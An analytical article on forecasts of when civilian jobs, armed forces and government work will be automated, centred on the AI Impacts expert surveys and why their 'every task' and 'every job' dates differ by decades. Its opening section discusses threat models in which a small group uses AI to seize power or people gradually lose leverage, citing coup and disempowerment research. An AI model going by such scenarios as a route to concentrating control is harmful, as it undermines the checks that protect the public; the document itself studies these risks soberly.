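# Forecasts of the Order in Which Jobs, Armed Forces and Government Will Be Automated

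## Three kinds of automation and what it means to forecast their order

Forecasts of automation estimate when machines will do work that people do now. Most concern ordinary jobs, fewer concern armed forces or government, and hardly any address which of the three will be automated first.

Labor automation means machines doing paid civilian work in place of people, such as driving a truck between two warehouses. Military automation means machines doing the work of armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, to command and the use of force. Administrative automation means machines doing the work of officials, such as processing claims, enforcing rules, advising and deciding. A typical task is to check a benefit claimant's income against tax records and then grant or refuse that month's payment. These categories overlap. A benefits caseworker,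 for example, is also a paid civilian and is included in any count of jobs, but acts for the state in a way that a truck driver does not.

### Why the order matters

The order matters because people have leverage when others need their work and they can withhold it. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse an order or carry it out so slowly that it fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators need soldiers for force, civil servants for government action and a broad workforce for economic output.

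Civilian workers are familiar with the link between leverage and scarcity. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of workers' views on AI stand-ins for their managers, participants expected employers to filter out people who refused and hire more compliant ones. One added that refusal would succeed in industries where talent is scarce. These are expectations, not observed outcomes, but the reasoning applies directly to automation, since a machine that can do the job is a replacement that is never scarce.

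Soldiers have a stronger form of leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence through step-by-step adoption of AI, argues that a government cannot antagonize its security forces too far, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. It adds that units and individual soldiers can refuse particular orders. South Korean commanders did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* judges that their refusal probably prevented something worse. Concern about losing this check is older than current AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. The check could also be lost without anyone intending it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate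 Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race commanders will replace human operators simply because machines are faster and potentially cheaper.

One reply is that machines might refuse too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* predicted that systems that choose their actions by human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite, and Forethought expects real pressure to make military and government systems obey the law and not only their commanders. If that pressure works, part of the check that human refusal provides would survive. Unlike a soldier's refusal, though, a machine's would have to be designed in advance, so it would depend on whoever specifies and updates the system.

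People could lose these kinds of leverage together or one at a time, and there are reasons to fear either. Forethought thinks that once AI can automate AI research, the abilities needed to replace every group may appear at around the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, also raises the possibility that automation will hit entire sectors at once. No group could then constrain a government by refusing to cooperate, and legislatures and courts would have little time to build other safeguards. If the losses are staggered, some groups can still refuse. For example, soldiers whom the state still needs can decline to break up a protest by workers who have already been replaced.

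When groups lose their leverage at different times, each loss can weaken the groups that remain. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it puts any pressure on institutions, so workers who could still halt production might be unable to organize. A slow loss also offers no obvious moment to resist. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, while sudden mass displacement would be hard to miss. A staggered loss protects people if the groups that still have leverage use it for those who have lost theirs, but if each group looks after itself, a government can deal with them one at a time. No country has gone through either kind of loss, so these arguments rest on incentives and not on direct evidence.

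### Four events that forecasts confuse

Feasibility is the point at which machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. Adoption is the use of machines for the work. Falling employment is a drop in the number of people doing the work. Dispensability is the point at which the employer, army or government could carry on if everyone in the role walked out, and the people in the role keep their leverage until then.

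In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to measurably affect society. They note that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. Software can spread much faster, so electrification is a poor guide to how long the lag will be for AI.

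Even people who insist on this distinction can lose track of it. Sarma and colleagues describe "full automation of labor", a milestone in the largest survey of AI researchers, as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's instructions to respondents were "Think feasibility, not adoption" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey also used two meanings of feasibility. A system for any of 39 tasks counted as feasible if a top laboratory could build it within a year if it chose to. For whole occupations, feasibility meant machines that work better and more cheaply than people, a standard that a laboratory demonstration would not meet.

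Benefits casework shows how far apart the four events can be. In 2017 Trelleborg, a Swedish city of 40,000, began to let software decide some applications for financial aid, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*. New applicants met a caseworker, then reapplied every month. For online applications, the software compared income and expenses with the previous month's, checked records from a database covering seven agencies, and returned a yes or no in under a minute. If circumstances had changed significantly, it passed the file to a person. It handled about one reapplication in three. The software was simple rule-based code, much less capable than current AI, and it made only part of the job feasible to automate.

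Adoption elsewhere was slow. In a survey published in 2019, 8% of Swedish municipalities used some form of automation and 40% planned to automate administrative work within a few years. In 2024 Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, put the share using such software in social assistance at around 10%. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but they show far less growth than municipalities had planned. The law was one obstacle. Almost everyone except Trelleborg and its lawyers thought the rules for local government barred a machine from making the decision, while national agencies, under a law changed in 2018, could pay parental benefits with no human involved.

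Adoption can also come before feasibility. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) automated some decisions on payments to the survivors of veterans, and its inspector general examined a year of them in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*. Almost all the automated decisions and notification letters had legal or procedural problems, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office. Task & Purpose describes one case in which the system took two days to approve $22,692 that the family was not due. Other tools have a narrower role or have not been put into use. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the states that have bought AI to flag possible problems in food-aid cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The VA told The War Horse that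 it had indefinitely paused a program that would propose disability ratings for staff to approve.

Employment can fall for reasons that have little to do with machines. The VA has lost 2,700 claims examiners to staff cuts since January 2025, a member of Congress said at a July 2026 hearing (FedScoop, *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*). A VA official said at the same hearing that a trained employee, never AI, decides every disability claim. Staff losses can then become a reason to adopt AI. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would still limit unsupervised AI agents to minimal privileges on closely monitored networks, and a customs adviser at the same event wanted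 to keep people in the loop.

All of these offices still need their caseworkers. A walkout in Trelleborg would have stopped every first application and about two-thirds of the monthly ones. In Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, 12 of 16 social workers left in protest when the municipality brought in the Trelleborg model in 2018, and by early 2020 it had not fully automated. There were also doubts about legality, so the resignations may not explain the delay. As staff numbers shrink, each remaining caseworker may even gain leverage, as long as nothing can proceed without staff approval. But a government willing to accept bad decisions could do without caseworkers before machines do the job well, and so before automation is feasible as the surveys define it.

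### How to read a probability forecast

A 50% date is the year by which a forecast gives an event an even chance of having happened, not the year in which the forecaster expects it. The survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A union or parliament that wants to secure protections while it can still bargain has more reason to watch the 10% date than the 50% date.

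The format has a history. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts for the years at which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents those three probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and asked for probabilities. To each person's three points they fitted a smooth cumulative curve from the gamma family, F(t), the probability that the event has happened by year t. They then averaged the curves:

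F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The group's 50% date is the year when this average reaches 50%, which may not be any respondent's own 50% date. For example, if one respondent gives an event a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives it 10%, the average for 2035 is 50%, though neither thinks the odds are even. The spread of the averaged curve reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Sampling error is separate and shrinks as more people answer. The 2023 survey estimated the average view more precisely than its predecessor because it had more respondents, even though their views had not converged.

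Wording adds further uncertainty, because people can answer the same question differently depending on how it is put, which is called a framing effect. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date for machines doing every task 34 years away, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. A ten-year gap between a labor forecast and a military one therefore means little if the two questions took different forms.

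Even when two forecasts use identical wording, the milestone with the earlier 50% date may not come first. Suppose one milestone has a 50% date of 2040 and another 2045, each with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 15 years. If the two dates are independent, the 2040 milestone comes first only about 59% of the time. If they are closely correlated (for example, 0.9), as they might be if the same progress in AI drives both, the figure rises to about 77%. Separate forecasts do not show how closely the dates are correlated. The forecasts' probability curves can also cross, so that one milestone has the earlier 10% date and the other the earlier 50% date.

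Conditional forecasts, which estimate one event on the assumption that another happens, come closer to the question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others what would happen to the US economy if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and separately how likely that was. On that assumption, economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, down from 62% now. The scenario specified what AI could do but left respondents to judge how widely it would be adopted, so the answer shows how far they think changes in employment could lag behind AI's capabilities. A similar question about armies is how likely they would be to still need soldiers if machines could already do nearly all civilian jobs.

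### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys of AI researchers have large samples (2,778 people in the 2023 survey) and respondents who know the technology directly, though Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A survey can rank milestones when it asks about them in the same terms, but the four occupations that Grace and colleagues asked about by name were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, not soldier or official. "Full automation of labor" covers every occupation, so read literally, its date is the point by which labor, military and administrative automation have all become feasible, whatever their order. The question also told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. This exclusion matters most for government, where the law may require a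 person to decide.

Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Panels can show whether views are changing, and researchers can check their short-range forecasts against events. Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented change decades away. A panel is most useful for forecasting order when the same members estimate dates for both a civilian milestone and a military or administrative one.

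Expert elicitation puts structured questions to a smaller group of people who know a particular field. Defense specialists know about procurement and command, and administrators know which decisions the law reserves for people, so both can say more about adoption than AI researchers can. But when a military panel and an economic panel give different forecasts, the difference may reflect who the panelists are as well as the subjects they were asked about. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within their groups than between them, which suggests that a small panel's date could depend heavily on who happened to be on it.

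A scenario is a detailed account of how events could unfold, and need not be the future its author thinks most likely. Scenarios are the richest source on order because the author has to put events in some sequence. The author also has to explain how one step leads to the next, such as why a government with automated offices would go on to automate its army, and readers can test that explanation. However, a scenario does not give readers a probability, and the author may have placed one event before another only to make the story work.

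## When AI researchers expect machines to do every task and every job

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every job by 2116. Most of the questions stayed the same across the three surveys, so the results also show how much researchers' views have changed.

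### Who answered which questions

The respondents had recently published papers at leading AI venues. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the 2016 round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They contacted 1,634 people who had published the year before at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, and 352 replied (21%). In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of those who had published at the same conferences the year before, because another survey was using the other half, and 738 replied (17%).

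The 2023 round covered six venues. In a pilot, people offered $50 replied much more often than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey reached about 18,500 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) replied. Grace and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

Since 85% of those invited in 2023 did not reply, the results could be skewed if those who replied think differently. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of both groups. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. But most of the characteristics they checked had no statistically significant link with the dates people gave. Region was one exception. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates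 in Asia expected machines to manage every task 11 years sooner than the rest, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply. Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the survey, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

AI Impacts kept its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) short by giving each respondent only some of the questions. Some participants estimated when machines will be able to do every task (1,714 usable answers), and others estimated when machines will be able to do every job (774). The second group also estimated when machines will be able to do four named occupations. In a separate part of the survey, each respondent gave dates for four of the 39 narrower tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task. Because AI Impacts divided people at random, the two groups should have held similar views on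 average, but no one had to reconcile a date for every task with a date for every job.

### What the questions said

The question about tasks concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

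A machine does not meet this standard if it matches a surgeon's skill at twice the cost, or if it only helps a surgeon work faster. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey used a less demanding standard, so its forecast dates should be earlier, all else being equal.

For jobs, respondents first estimated when four occupations would become "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Last, they estimated when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would arrive, the point when "all occupations are fully automatable" in this sense. The instructions about human advantages and feasibility were the same as for HLMI, but the assumption about undisrupted science did not appear in this sequence.

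Both questions are about when machines could do the work, not when people will lose their jobs. A respondent who thought that machines could outperform every tax inspector by 2040, but that no government would let them do the job, should still have answered 2040.

### The dates

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| HLMI: 10% date | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
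| HLMI: 50% date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL: 10% date | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL: 50% date | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 counts include answers that AI Impacts would have removed under its later rules. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2136 in their text and 2138 in an appendix. The 2138 date matches the original paper's figure of 122 years from 2016.

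In every round, the 50% date for all jobs is more than 60 years after the 50% date for all tasks, though the definitions suggest that the two should arrive at about the same time. The 10% dates are much closer together, ten years apart in 2023. A union that wants to act before there is a serious chance of losing its leverage would plan for the late 2020s if it relied on the forecast for tasks, or the late 2030s if it relied on the forecast for jobs. If it used the 50% dates instead, it would plan for the middle of this century or for the next century.

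The forecasts are also unstable. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023. The FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The wider range of venues in 2023 does not explain the change, because researchers from the two original conferences differed from the others that year by only about three months on HLMI and six years on FAOL. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the simplest explanation is that researchers changed their minds after an eventful year.

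All of these dates reflect what researchers believed when they were surveyed. The 2023 round appears to be the latest that AI Impacts has published, as the October 2025 journal paper contains no newer results. Respondents to that round answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release and had not seen any of the later progress in AI.

### The order of the four occupations

For 2023, Grace and colleagues show the dates of the four occupations only in a chart. The chart is in date order and the paper states the dates of several tasks on it, so the occupations' dates can be narrowed down. The original 2016 paper groups AI researchers by the region where they had studied.

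| Occupation | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Early to mid-2030s |
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | After surgeon, before 2116 |

On these dates, sales staff and truck drivers would become replaceable at about the same time, surgeons around two decades later, and AI researchers later still. The order of the first two is uncertain, since truck drivers came first in the 2016 round and sales staff in the 2023 round. Both rounds show a large gap between these two jobs and the other two, which take many years of training. The gap does not separate physical from mental work, because driving and surgery are both physical and AI research is almost entirely mental.

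The late date for AI researchers matters most for the wider order because Forethought thinks that automating AI research could make every group replaceable at around the same time. If AI research is one of the last jobs that machines can do, that sudden loss of leverage would come after many other occupations had become replaceable one by one. If AI research is automated early, the long intervals in the table could become much shorter.

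The late date is open to doubt. In the same survey, according to Grace and colleagues, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, or by about 2042. They must have thought the job involves much more than producing papers. They know the work and may be right, but they may also overrate its difficulty. When they named occupations they thought likely to be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. The date is also unusually volatile. AI Impacts notes that it became a quarter of a century earlier between 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the date for truck drivers hardly moved among the respondents for whom Grace and colleagues tested the change.

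Some of the answers are also inconsistent. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of all occupations 104 years away, even though that includes AI researchers, whose automation they put 109 years away. In 2023, the forecast date for automating surgeons was later than the date for automating every task, although surgery is made up of tasks. The survey is better evidence that researchers expected truck drivers to be replaceable long before surgeons than it is of any specific number of years between occupations.

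### How three answers become one curve

Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a probability with a number of years. In 2023, the median answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) among respondents who had to supply the years were a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50, according to a reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

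AI Impacts first removes sets of answers in which the probability that an event has happened falls in later years, which is impossible. It keeps answers of "never" and records them as 100 million years.

It then fits the gamma curve mentioned earlier to each person's three points:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here F(t) is the probability that the event has happened within t years, k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches or compresses it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The fit uses the k and θ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. For the answers above, k is about 1.6 and θ is about 16 years, and the curve comes within about a percentage point of all three.

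Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Using curves flexible enough to match every answer made little difference to the overall result.

The last step is to average everyone's curves year by year. Averaging affects the result far more than the type of curve does, especially for FAOL. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the respondents form two large clusters, one that thinks full automation almost certain by then and one that gives it almost no chance. The 50% date of 2116 therefore falls between these two groups, and few respondents may hold a view close to it. The averaged curve also rises very slowly after its 50% date. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, which uses the same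 method and gets a 50% date of 2110, the chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean gives people with extreme views less influence. Adamczewski pooled the answers on tasks and jobs, took the medians, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and pooling assumes that the two questions are about the same thing. But the result shows how much of the gap between 2047 and 2116 depends on how analysts present the answers. Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on the curve, never just the 50% date.

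### Why the format of the question changes the date

Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities format, and the other half gave probabilities for set periods, the fixed-years format. Each person had the same format throughout. The longest period for HLMI was 40 years instead of the usual 50, because of a mistake in the first survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.

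Someone with a settled view would produce the same curve in either format. For example, a respondent who believes there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years would answer 20 years if AI Impacts asked when the chance reaches 50%, and 50% if it asked for the chance within 20 years. In practice, the two halves gave different answers. People who supplied years typically put the 50% point at 20 years, but people who supplied probabilities typically gave HLMI only a 30% chance within 20 years and did not reach 50% until the 40-year question. Fitting and averaging the curves produces the gap described earlier, with a 50% date 17 years away when people supplied years and 34 when they supplied probabilities.

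The same thing happened with forecasts about sales staff. People asked for a probability by 2043 typically said 50%. Of those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that most respondents have no settled probability curve in mind and build their answers from the numbers in the question. Asking for the year when HLMI is 90% likely almost presumes that it will arrive, while asking for its probability within ten years makes it easy to enter zero. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research, so they averaged the two in their 2017 paper, and AI Impacts has done the same since. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI, 24 years away, falls between the results for the two formats.

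The fixed-years format creates a further problem for FAOL because its questions stopped at 2073, 50 years ahead, and respondents gave an average chance of only 25% that full automation would happen by then. This half of the sample's contribution to the 2116 date therefore comes from extending the fitted curves decades beyond the last year they were asked about.

The format does not undermine the order of the four occupations, because each person dated all four using a single format.

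### No question about armies or government offices

None of the three surveys asked when machines would be able to do the work of armed forces or government offices. The narrower tasks they asked about include folding laundry, winning at poker and wiring a house, but not planning a patrol or ruling on a benefit claim. Respondents could have named soldiers or officials as an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable. The five most common categories of answer in 2023 were computing and mathematics, the sciences, healthcare, management, and arts and media. Some senior officials would count as managers, but neither the military nor public administration appears as a category of its own.

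The questions that come closest to asking about order are from Grace and colleagues, who asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 47% said the same of near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the question does not separate the two, so these answers don't show that researchers expect AI to strengthen rulers before it displaces workers.

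The civilian dates also cannot be applied directly to military jobs. Army supply drivers do much the same work as other truck drivers, so a date of about 2035 for truck drivers is some evidence about them. But they may also have to drive under fire, on damaged roads and without a satellite signal, which could make their work harder to automate. On the other hand, a commander may consider the risk to drivers' lives as well as the price of a machine. A machine that is too expensive for a haulage firm could then be worth buying for an army, and soldiers could become replaceable in that role before civilians do.

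## Why the date for every job falls decades after the date for every task

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job as well. According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by a former employee of AI Impacts, the surveys' lead author meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. If so, HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL, and for any year t:

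P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The forecasts break this rule. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 results gives a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance that they can do every job by 2051. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the two dates. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys, so a chance difference between the two groups of respondents is a poor explanation.

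Most readers never learn that the gap exists. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### How much of the gap is in the answers themselves

The median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, already differ widely:

| | Every task (HLMI) | Every job (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
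| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

People who gave years typically put an even chance of automating every job 50 years after an even chance of automating every task. So most of the gap comes from people's answers, though the analysis then widens it.

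Much of the gap comes from the half of the sample that gave probabilities, because their curves run far past the 50 years that the questions covered. Fitting the survey's gamma curve to the median answers of 0%, 2% and 10% puts a 50% chance of full automation about 150 years away, around 2170. If the last answer had been 15%, the curve would have reached 50% more than four decades sooner, after a little over 100 years. Few people could defend a difference of five percentage points in their answer. The curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so it treats a respondent who doubts that full automation will ever happen as sure that it will happen in the distant future.

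Very long answers have a more limited effect, because AI Impacts averages probabilities and not years. For any date this century, "never" counts the same as "in 10,000 years", as a chance of about zero. Those zeros still delay the 50% date. If 30% of respondents give an event no chance by some year, the other 70% must average 71% before the group reaches 50%. Among people who supplied years for FAOL, the mean answer for an even chance was 784,000 years, because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. Fewer than 1% of them can have answered "never", or the mean would be higher.

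Another way to combine forecasts gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n respondents' odds together and takes the nth root. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The ordinary average is nearly the same for both pairs (5.5% and 5.05%), while the method based on odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. This method fails on the survey data because many fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one decides the result. When Adamczewski capped the extreme values to make it work, the survey's ordinary average was roughly equivalent to using the odds method with every forecast below 10% treated as 10% and every forecast above 90% treated as 90%. The ordinary average therefore discards a lot of information, given that the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% points.

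None of these choices removes the gap. Adamczewski took medians and plotted the two questions separately, and the curves were still very different. The pooled date of 2073 weights the two questions equally, so it is a compromise between the two sets of answers and does not explain why they differ.

### Expecting science to be disrupted

Only the HLMI question, which was about tasks, included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a ban to halt AI research could therefore give an early date for tasks and a late date for jobs without contradiction.

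The answers show how likely respondents would have to think such a disruption was. On average, they gave every task a 34.7% chance within 20 years and every job a 12.3% chance. If machines that can do every task can also do every job, then:

P(FAOL) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI if no disruption)

12.3% ≥ P(no disruption) × 34.7%

The chance of no disruption could then be at most about 35%, so if this assumption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to see roughly a 65% chance that something seriously sets back science within 20 years. This calculation is rough because it treats the whole group as one forecaster, but 65% is a high probability to attribute to an unstated belief. The former AI Impacts employee doubts that climate change, nuclear war or a much worse pandemic is likely enough on this timescale, and notes that COVID did not delay AI by decades. The former employee also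 suspects that few respondents read the wording so closely. The missing assumption may explain some of the gap, but probably not much.

### Letting law, trust and adoption into the answer

Respondents may have answered the question about jobs as if it asked when machines will replace people. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sounds like a property of a machine. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire reinforced this difference by asking some people how likely it was that HLMI "exists" by a given year, and others how likely it was that full automation "will happen". A respondent thinking about adoption would give a later date to allow for licensing rules, patients who want a human surgeon, and laws that reserve decisions for officials.

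Sarma and colleagues read the question this way in their RAND review. Anyone who relies on that reading will mistake the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 for a forecast of how long society will need to adopt machines that already outperform people.

Respondents had little excuse for making the same mistake. At the start of the questions about jobs, they read an instruction to ignore adoption, and they read a reminder just before they named the last job to be automated. The definition of FAOL then required only that machines "could be built" to do each job, which is, if anything, easier to satisfy than HLMI's requirement that machines "can accomplish" every task.

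People do skim instructions, so the order in which they placed the occupations is better evidence. Regulators and patients have a say in who performs surgery, while an AI company can automate its own research as soon as that pays. Respondents nevertheless expected surgeons to be automated before AI researchers, the reverse of the order we would expect if law and trust had driven their answers. Concerns about adoption may have led some people to give later dates, but they cannot explain why AI researchers, whose job has some of the weakest barriers to adoption, came last of the four occupations.

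Competition could also keep any real delay short. In a comment on *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a reader argues that a firm that automated every job except the chief executive's would be held back by the executive and lose to a rival that had automated that job too. This argument is weaker for a benefits office, which has no competitors.

### Seeing a job as more than its tasks

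The former employee's best guess is that the gap comes from how people interpret "task". They may picture something narrow and well specified, such as checking an applicant's income against tax records. But a caseworker also has to notice when the form does not fit a family's circumstances and work out what to do about it. If respondents did not count such loosely defined responsibilities as tasks, they could consistently expect machines to do every task long before machines can do every job.

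The dates for AI research fit this account, since respondents expected machines to write a good machine-learning paper decades before they could do an AI researcher's whole job. Part of that gap comes from the stricter standard for jobs, which also required machines to be cheaper than people. But cost alone seems unlikely to add decades to a job done mostly on computers.

Grace and colleagues suggested in their 2024 preprint that some people may have included physical work when they thought about jobs but not when they thought about tasks. They based this on testing the questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, testers took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. This may well have happened with some respondents, but it cannot be the main cause, because the AI researcher's job involves almost no physical work and respondents still dated its automation later than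 HLMI.

In a comment on the LessWrong post, the same reader gives a more political explanation. Automating every job would include managing firms and running governments, which would mean handing control to AI, and researchers who think of AI as a tool may place that possibility in the distant future. If this were common, respondents should often have named managers or political leaders as the last to be automated. In 2023, 49 respondents named a management occupation, about half as many as named one in computing and mathematics. Most seem to have been thinking about the difficulty of the work rather than who would be in charge.

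### Naming the last job first

Just before people forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL), they chose the job they thought would be automated last and estimated when that would happen. They therefore had a specific, hard-to-automate job in mind, and full automation could not come before that job was automated.

Changes between surveys suggest that people used the last job as a guide to the date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who supplied years, using averages that leave out the most extreme responses. The time until a 50% chance fell by 38 years for FAOL and 32 years for the last job, but by only 12 years for HLMI. The estimate for the last job is imprecise, with a 95% range of 5 to 59 years. The similar falls for FAOL and the last job don't show that respondents made a mistake, since the date for all jobs should follow the date for the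 last one. The people asked about tasks may be the ones who erred, by failing to think of the hardest task.

The LessWrong post suggests that examples influenced both groups, because people asked about HLMI had first seen four of the 39 narrower tasks, most of them easier than the four jobs. But the 2022 questionnaire asked about HLMI in the first of its seven parts and about the narrower tasks in the fifth. Examples therefore seem to have influenced only the people asked about jobs, by priming them to think of hard cases. The only example given to those asked about HLMI was a jury member.

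Thinking about particular jobs may also make people take the word "all" more literally. Suppose an economy has 50 jobs and, by some year, each has an independent 98% chance of being automatable. The chance that all 50 are automatable is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each of 50 jobs has a 98% chance of being automatable, and the jobs are independent, the chance that all 50 are automatable is only 36%. Each job would need a probability of 98.6% for an even chance of full automation. Real jobs are not independent, because the same advance in AI could make many of them automatable at once. If all 50 became automatable together, the chance would be 98%, so the true figure probably lies between 36% and 98%.

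This arithmetic explains why the date for every job should be much later than the date for a typical job, but it does not justify a later date for every job than for every task, because the same reasoning applies to tasks. If each of the 50 jobs consists of 20 different tasks, and machines have an independent 98% chance of being able to do each task, the chance that they can do all 1,000 is about one in 600 million. A respondent who applied the reasoning to both questions would therefore give a date for every task no earlier than the date for every job. The reasoning can help to explain the gap only if people applied it to jobs and not to tasks. This is plausible because the group asked about jobs had just named the hardest job it could think of, while the group asked about tasks had not been asked to name anything.

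### Surveys that asked for less than everything

If the last few tasks or jobs cause the delay, the forecast date for automating 90% of them should be much earlier than the date for all of them. In the example with 50 jobs, the chance that at least 45 are automatable is above 99.9%, compared with 36% for all 50.

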